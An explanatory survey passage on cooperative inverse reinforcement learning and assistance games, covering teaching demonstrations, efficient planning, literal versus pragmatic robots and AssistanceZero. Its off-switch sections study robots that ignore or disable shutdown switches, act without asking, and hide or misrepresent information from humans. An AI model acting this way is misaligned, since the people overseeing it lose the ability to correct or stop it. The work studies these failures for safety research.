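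This kind of IRL looks for a reward function whose typical paths have the same feature totals as the demonstration. A teacher can use that. If φ(τ) stands for the feature totals along a path τ, and φ_θ for the totals the robot would expect to see on average from someone with the true θ, the teacher chooses the path that maximises

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward the path earns, and the second is a penalty, weighted by η, for giving the robot a misleading impression. On one map with two areas of high reward, the teacher visited both, while the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little from the expert about the rest of the map.

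Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration on the same 500 randomly drawn sets of weights. The table gives the averages from Hadfield-Menell's thesis. Regret is the reward the robot loses by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones.

| | Regret, 3 features | Regret, 10 features | Error in inferred rewards, 3 features | Error in inferred rewards, 10 features |
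|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert** | 11.3 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| **Teacher** | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 13.3 |

With ten features, teaching cut the regret by almost three quarters, although the inferred rewards were only slightly more accurate. The robot apparently learned what mattered for its later choices without learning the whole reward function.

Teaching worked best when the robot assumed that the human's behaviour was moderately noisy. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many reward functions that have the same best path. The teacher in all these tests was an algorithm that knew how the robot would interpret its path, so the results show how much teaching can help but not whether people teach this way.

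### A faster way to compute the best pair

A planner can avoid searching through the human's prescriptions. It can search over robot policies alone, pair each with the human's best response, and still find the highest payoff that any pair of policies can achieve. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that this best response is easy to find because the human has full information.

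Standard POMDP planning works backwards from the last step and builds up conditional plans. A plan σ for the robot consists of an action aᴿ and a rule v, which says which plan to follow next after each human action. For every plan, the planner stores its value α_σ(s, θ) in each hidden state. The human knows both s and θ, so these stored values are exactly what the human needs to compare actions. The update for a new plan is

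α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ)

where the sum runs over next states s′. Once the robot's plan is fixed, what the human does under one goal has no effect on the payoff under another, so the planner can take the maximum separately for each θ. With four human actions and ten goals, it compares 40 values in each world state instead of 4¹⁰, or about a million, prescriptions. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal, and that each step takes less time and memory by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

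They tested the update on a cooking game in which each player can add one ingredient per step or wait. Both players get a reward of 1 if they complete the recipe the human wants. The table gives the time needed to find the best robot policy when the game has two ingredients.

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
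| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method did not finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The modified update also improves approximate planners. With four recipes and four ingredients, a tree search limited to 30,000 samples reached an average value of 0.63 with the modified update and 0.43 without it.

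In the solutions, the human also teaches the robot. Suppose the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and the robot starts by adding meat. A human who ignores the robot might add meat or bread for a sandwich, or any of the three ingredients for soup. If they choose at random among these and add bread, the robot can infer only that a sandwich is 60 per cent likely. In the optimal pair of policies, the human adds tomatoes for soup and waits for a sandwich. Waiting adds no ingredient, but it shows the robot which dish to make, and the two can finish either recipe in the second step. Adding bread for a sandwich would work equally well if the robot expected it, so the best pair is not unique. In games with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always made the right dish, while the IRL pair failed up to half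 the time.

The planner still has to consider many robot plans. Even in a single exchange, a robot with ten actions has 10¹⁰ possible plans for responding to ten possible human actions.

### When one action reveals the goal

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games where a much shorter calculation finds the optimum. In its version of CIRL, the human moves first at each step and the robot sees the move before responding. The paper starts from a literal robot, which assumes that the human ignores it, and shows that what such a robot can learn has an upper limit.

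Suppose the human takes an action that would be optimal for a lone person under either of two goals. The true goal has k equally good actions, the other goal has m, and a perfectly rational lone person would pick among them at random. If the robot's prior probability for the true goal is b, its belief after seeing the action is

mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

This stays below 1 even if the robot assumes perfect rationality, and when k = m it equals the prior, so the robot learns nothing.

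In the test task, a human and a robot have stacked one block on another, and each has one more to place, either at the side or on top. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs two blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. The reward is 1 for each correct block and -1 for each wrong one.

| Human, then robot | Human wants the wide shape | Human wants the tall shape |
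|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

A lone builder who wants the wide shape must start at the side, while one who wants the tall shape can start at the side or on top, so k = 1 and m = 2. Let the robot's prior for the wide shape be 0.2. If the human places a block at the side, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises only to 1/3, so it places a block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human places a block on top, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. The human therefore cannot get the wide shape, and the same is true for any prior below 1/3.

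One round of best responses solves this. First, the human responds to a literal robot that occasionally makes mistakes, choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected payoff. At a prior of 0.2, the human's expected payoffs are:

| | Human places a block at the side | Human places a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants the wide shape** | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| **Wants the tall shape** | 1.32 | 1.76 |

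A human who wants the tall shape now prefers the top, because the robot is surer of the goal afterwards and makes fewer mistakes. Each goal then has its own action, so the robot reads "side" as the wide shape and "top" as the tall one, and the pair earns 2 under either goal. This depends on the robot's small chance of mistakes. A literal robot that never erred would build the tall shape whichever action the human chose, so the human would be indifferent between them and neither would indicate the goal.

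Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the same procedure finds an optimal equilibrium under two conditions. No action may be a best choice for the human under more than one goal, and every signal must let the pair earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. When both conditions hold, the robot knows the goal after one action and the pair earns as much as any pair could, so the policies are a team optimum and therefore a Nash equilibrium. Once the planner has solved the game for a robot that knows the goal, checking the conditions and finding the signals takes time proportional to |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴿ|.

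The conditions are restrictive, since the human needs at least as many actions as there are goals. The office-supplies game doesn't meet them because it has three human actions and infinitely many goals, and because the human gives up some immediate reward to teach. One round of best responses works in that game too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The test consisted of calculating the robot's belief after one move, for a range of priors and levels of human rationality. With a prior of 1 per cent for the wide shape, the literal robot's belief in that shape never rises above 2 per cent after a block is placed at the side. The pragmatic robot's belief approaches certainty, provided it assumes that the human is rational enough to act on small differences in payoff.

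### Learning over many rounds

In the games so far, someone computes both policies before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask whether a human and an assistant can learn a good pair of policies by playing repeatedly. In each of T rounds the human sees a goal, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the robot in the original CIRL game, the assistant can learn from these rewards. The measure of success is

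regret = (1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players earn)

Without any prior agreement, the algorithms keep regret over T rounds to the order of T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks like T^(−1/4). Cutting that shortfall to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. With some prior agreement, regret falls to the order of T^(1/2), and the same cut takes 100 times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on the T^(1/2) rate by more than logarithmic factors.

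Like Malik and colleagues' update, the method searches over the assistant's policies and lets the human respond optimally. An assistant policy is a menu that pairs each human action with a response, and the human picks the best item for the current goal. Suppose there are six equally likely goals, the human can send only one of two signals, and the assistant has three tools. One serves goals 1 to 4, another serves goals 1, 2 and 5, and the third serves goals 3, 4 and 6. The first tool is worth 4/6 on its own but adds only 2/6 if the second is already on the menu. This property of diminishing returns, called submodularity, lets an efficient algorithm guarantee at least a 1 − 1/e share of the optimum.

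The two players must then reach such a menu separately. The human runs the planning algorithm for both players and follows the human half of its plan, which changes only about √T times. For each human action, the assistant runs a separate standard learning algorithm that adapts quickly when the best response changes. To achieve the faster rate, the players agree in advance on a code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies. The human can then use its actions to tell the assistant each new policy, so the assistant doesn't have to discover it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't know whether the faster rate is possible without such a code.

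The example with three tools also shows why the guarantee stops at 1 − 1/e. Choosing the most useful tool first and then the best addition serves five of the six goals, whereas the second and third tools together serve all six. Finding the best selection is the maximum coverage problem, which asks for k sets from a list that together contain as many elements as possible. Any such problem can be written as an assistance game in which the elements are goals, the sets are assistant actions and the human has k signals with no other effect. The pair's best expected payoff is then the largest share of elements that k sets can cover. Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a 1 − 1/e share of the best coverage is NP-hard, so guaranteeing more than that share of the best payoff in assistance games is also NP-hard, even when they last for one exchange. An efficient learner that guaranteed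 a larger share could find good selections by playing against randomly drawn goals. That would imply RP = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm.

The learning guarantees also assume that the sequence of goals does not depend on how the players behave. They can fail if an adversary picks each goal after studying the history. With three goals and two signals, the pair can get a goal right more than half the time only if some signal leads the assistant to that goal with probability above one half. Each signal can do this for only one goal, so the adversary can always pick a goal that the pair gets right at most half the time. In hindsight, some fixed pair of policies would have been right in at least two thirds of the rounds by ignoring the rarest goal. Over T rounds, the players therefore fall short of the best fixed pair by at least T/6. With five goals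 and four signals, they earn less than a 1 − 1/e share of what that pair would earn.

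## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with people who do not follow the plan

The best pair of policies in a CIRL game helps only if both players follow it, and no designer can program the human. In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it infeasible to make both players follow a set policy, though they suggest that the optimal pair could help people become better teachers. A robot designed for an ideal partner can do worse with real people than a simpler robot. It may also ignore an order to switch off if its designer gave it the wrong reward function. When each side knows something the other doesn't, the best plan may require the robot to act without asking or to hide information, even though both want the same thing.

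### What the guarantee assumes

The optimal policy pair achieves its predicted payoff with a real person only if four conditions hold. The table uses the office-supplies, block-building and lava examples to show what can go wrong when each condition fails.

| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The robot's set of possible reward functions includes the true one | The person has no room for more supplies, and the robot could choose to make nothing. But more supplies are better under every θ the robot considers, so it makes at least 90 items whatever the person does first. |
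| Both players start from the same prior | A person thinks a literal robot's prior for the wide shape is 0.4, so that one block at the side will be enough to get it. The prior is really 0.2, and the robot builds the tall shape. |
| The human best-responds to the robot | A person who wants the tall shape ignores the robot and starts at the side. A robot that expects teaching builds the wide shape. |
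| Both players use the same equilibrium | The person takes a route that means "lava is good" in one code, and the robot reads it in the opposite code. |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the choice between several optimal pairs to future work. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies one solution, in which the robot announces its policy before the human chooses. If the robot knows the reward and announces its half of an optimal pair, any best response by the human earns the optimal payoff, so the two don't need a convention.

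At first only the human knows the reward, so the robot has to learn it from how the human responds to different policies. In one experiment, the robot unlocked doors in a maze while a simulated human steered a cart towards rewards whose locations the robot didn't know. The robot learned much more by changing the layout between episodes than by repeatedly watching the human in the same layout. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, there may be no single policy that is best to announce from every starting position.

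### Whether to assume that people teach

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption does less harm when it is wrong: the literal robot's, that people ignore it, or the pragmatic robot's, that they are trying to teach it. Let H₀ be a human who ignores the robot, and let the literal robot R₀ be the best response to H₀. Let H₁ be a human who teaches, and who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. The pragmatic robot R₁ is the best response to H₁. In any common-payoff game,

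U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, the second because of how H₁ is defined, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. So a robot that mistakes a teacher for a literal human never does worse than one that mistakes a literal human for a teacher.

In the block task, with a prior of 0.2 for the wide shape, the average payoffs are:

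| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Human who teaches** | 1.6 | 2 |
| **Human who ignores the robot** | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Of the people who want the tall shape and ignore the robot, half start at the side, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wide shape. In this task, the pragmatic robot has the higher average payoff only if more than half of all people teach.

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data that Ho and colleagues collected from 60 people in 2016. Each person moved through small grids towards a goal worth 10 points. The grids had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. Ho and colleagues told the other group that a learner would see each demonstration and then act in a different grid, and that its members would also earn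 the learner's points. Milli and Dragan's robots then had to infer the reward function from each demonstration.

The pragmatic robot was less accurate with people from the first group than the literal robot was with people from the second, as the theory predicts. But even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though not statistically significantly so. In simulations where the human followed the teaching model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better, so real people must have taught differently from the model.

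One reason is that some people in the second group apparently didn't teach. The teaching model fitted better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90 per cent, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still the more accurate of the two, so people must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

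A model that predicts human behaviour better would not necessarily infer people's goals better. Milli and Dragan give an example with two goals and nine observed actions. Three of the actions are ambiguous, and two of those came from people with the second goal. In one model, people with either goal take the ambiguous action a third of the time. A second model changes this to two thirds for people with the second goal. The first model makes the nine actions four times as likely, but it treats each ambiguous action as equally good evidence for both goals. The true goals behind the nine actions therefore have a joint probability of 0.125 under the first model and 0.148 under the second.

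Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that average accuracy is not all that matters. They argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the result because it responds more to what they do, even if its model of them is wrong. In the block task with a prior of 0.2, for example, a person can get the wide shape from the pragmatic robot but not from the literal one, and someone who wants the tall shape can learn to start on top. Whether people would learn this is unknown. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's test had no human participants, and the people in Milli and Dragan's data never saw how the robots interpreted their demonstrations.

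### When a robot lets a person switch it off

A robot that maximises a person's payoff can have a reason to let that person stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show this with a common-payoff game in which the robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, the robot's incentive to wait is

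Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the expected payoff from waiting minus the payoff from the better of the two alternatives. A human who makes no mistakes allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

For example, suppose U is either 4 or −6, and the robot believes it is 4 with probability p. Acting at once earns 10p − 6 on average. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting earns 4p(1 − e) − 6(1 − p)e.

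| Robot's probability that the action is good | Payoff from acting at once | Payoff from waiting, if the human makes no mistakes | Robot prefers to wait if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 7% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | Never |

The more confident a robot is that its action is good, the fewer human mistakes it tolerates. If it is certain, it has nothing to learn from the human, so any chance of a human mistake makes it act without waiting for the human. Sometimes a designer would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

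People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 2, the human wrongly stops the good action about 12 per cent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one about 5 per cent of the time. At p = 0.75 the robot still waits, because waiting earns 2.57 and acting earns 1.5. At p = 0.95 it acts at once, because waiting earns only 3.33. If the robot's belief about U is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the general formula is

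Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

Here π′(U) measures how strongly the human's choice responds to a change in U. The robot therefore waits if it is uncertain enough and the human's choices depend strongly enough on what the action is worth.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so a designer can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra caution reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Asking can also take up the human's time. At p = 0.95 a perfect answer is worth only 0.3, so the robot would act at once if asking lowered the payoff by more than that. If the robot could learn U in some other way, it might disable its switch, learn U, and then decide for itself.

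### Wrong rewards and wrong priors

These results assume that the robot reasons from a correct model. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that people most need an off switch when the robot's design contains a mistake, and that the theorems don't cover this case.

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ and recommends an option. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates the value of the risky option as 2 + 52θ. This is at least 2 for either value of θ, so the robot ignores the human's advice and always chooses the risky option. If θ is 1, the payoff is −50. Even if the human always recommends the better option and every other robot follows the advice, the expected payoff is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

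An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that continuing is worth 2 or 54 and stopping is worth 0. The bound for nearly equal payoffs doesn't help either, because the robot's calculation is wrong by 104 when θ is 1. A mistaken prior can have the same effect. A robot whose prior gives no probability to an action being harmful is in the last row of the off-switch table, however harmful the action is.

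Carey considers several repairs:

- The designer can force the robot to obey every order to stop. The human can then recommend the safe option and stop any robot that takes the risky one, for an expected payoff of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can avoid the situations where the order works, it will.
- The designer can reward the robot for stopping. A large reward makes it stop even when it is working properly.
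- The designer can make the reward for stopping equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing. The robot then has no reason to resist the order, but it may still dismantle the switch if the parts are slightly useful for something else.

Milli and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a robot should obey for a trial period and keep obeying afterwards if it could not predict the human's orders. Carey points out that this test fails if the robot can't tell two actions apart. If it records both a good action and a bad one as "a", it predicts "a" correctly every time, passes the test and then performs the bad action.

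*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate over whether a CIRL robot should treat an order to stop as evidence about its reward. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with correct beliefs never lowers the expected payoff by overruling the human. Carey's examples violate that condition, so they don't refute the theorem, but they show how much the result depends on the robot's beliefs being correct.

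*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure a CIRL robot shuts down when it should. The robot must know the human's values from what it has observed, know what the human has observed, and be able to shut itself down. The human must also never ask it to stop when continuing would be better. These conditions are demanding, and a robot that already knows the human's values needs an off switch much less.

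Carey prefers to give the robot a small, separately verified module that obeys orders to stop, along with a slight incentive to keep the module, and thinks this design is feasible within CIRL. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent maximising a single reward function can meet all of a standard set of five criteria for accepting correction in every problem where the agent can switch itself off, tamper with its reward or take catastrophic actions. The paper instead proposes an agent that follows several rewards in a strict order of priority, rather than simply maximising the payoff it shares with the human, so that no amount of success at its task can outweigh safety.

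### When both sides have private information

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation. In one example, a robot has a program that the human may want to run. The human knows whether the computer is old or new, and the robot knows whether the program is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the program, and not running it earns 0.

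| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| **Old computer** | 3 | −5 |
| **New computer** | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks first, a human with the old computer cannot tell the program worth 3 from the one worth −5 and has to refuse both, so the average payoff is 1. If the robot instead runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the human can infer from being asked that the robot has the new program, and the average payoff is 1.75. This is the only optimal pair of policies, although the human is perfectly rational and both players want the same thing.

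Garber and colleagues prove several general results about such games:

- If the human knows everything the robot knows, some optimal pair has the robot always ask. If the robot knows everything the human knows, some optimal pair has it never ask.
- As in any team, more information never lowers the best achievable payoff, but giving the human more, or the robot less, can make the robot ask less often.
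- If the robot can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always ask. If it can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing one more can take it from always asking to almost never asking.

Simple ways of making a robot defer more can therefore backfire. The results about payoffs also assume that the human works out what the robot's question implies. If the human doesn't, more information can lower the payoff.

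A robot can also have reasons to limit what the human sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effects and reward but give the human more information. They identify three reasons for a robot that shares the human's payoff to take such an action:

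- **To pass on what it knows.** Suppose the human has to choose from a list, and only the robot knows which items will work. If all the robot can do is hide items, it should hide the ones that won't work.
- **To learn what the human wants.** Someone who simply picks the option that looks best may reveal more about their preferences if the robot misrepresents the options.
- **To make a decision easier.** Suppose one option is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A person who sees the exact values, and chooses the better option with probability 1/(1 + exp(−difference)), earns 3.86 on average. A person who learns only which option is better treats it as worth 4 and earns 3.93.

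If the person and the robot can communicate freely in both directions, some optimal pair of policies involves neither hiding items nor misrepresenting options. But the robot may still do better by simplifying choices for a person who makes mistakes, even when neither has private information.

Hiding items can be informative if the human knows the robot's policy. If the robot hides exactly the items that won't work, a human who knows this can infer that the items still listed will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that when one takes the robot's whole policy into account, some optimal pair of policies never withholds information unnecessarily. A human who knows the robot's policy can still judge correctly how likely each state of the world is. In practice, people may not know the policy, and finding an optimal pair is as hard as solving a general Dec-POMDP.

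### Building houses with real people

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) build a model of how people act, keep it fixed and train an assistant to respond to it, rather than looking for an equilibrium. In their task, a human and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the human can see the plan. The players share a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, while earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

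To build their model of the human, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people. In half of the sessions, an experienced player acted as the assistant. People working alone completed 80 per cent of a house in ten minutes. Models that only maximised the reward were unrealistically fast and completed 99 per cent or more. A model that imitated the recorded actions predicted people's behaviour best, but its small errors built up, so it completed only 41 per cent. The final model, whose search favours actions that are both rewarding and typical of people, completed 75 per cent.

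Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning method, produced assistants that built almost nothing. Most blocks they placed early in training were wrong, and the shared reward also depended on what the human did. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous. The payoff would no longer be common, so the assistant could gain by preventing the human from placing blocks.

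In Laidlaw and colleagues' own method, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the plan and the human's next action, and a search uses these predictions to compare possible moves and choose one. They compared it with two imitation methods, modelled on how developers train coding assistants and chatbots. One learns to predict what the human will do next, and the other adds further training on the recordings of the experienced assistant. The table shows results with the final human model, on houses outside the training set.

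| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts human actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with real people. After a practice build, each participant built the same house four more times in random order: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, as it often removed the remaining wrong blocks after someone broke one or two.

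So an assistant can help real people even when neither side follows its part of an optimal pair of policies. But the human model did not adapt to AssistanceZero during training, so people who learned to teach the assistant might do even better. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually the last stage of chatbot training, which Laidlaw and colleagues considered hard to apply to this task.

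### Several people with different goals

A robot that serves several people can no longer share one payoff with all of them. Suppose a robot makes office supplies for two people and maximises the sum of their payoffs. One person has θ = 0.6 and slightly prefers paperclips, while the other has θ = 0.3 and prefers staples. If both reveal their preferences truthfully, the robot makes 50 of each item, and each person gets a payoff of 50. If the first person acts as if θ were 1, the robot makes 90 paperclips, which gives that person 54 and the other 27.

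Being truthful gives the highest total payoff but, unlike a team optimum, is not an equilibrium, because the first person gains by exaggerating. The total also depends on the arbitrary scale of each person's payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending CIRL to groups with competing goals by borrowing from mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules under which self-interested people produce a good collective outcome.
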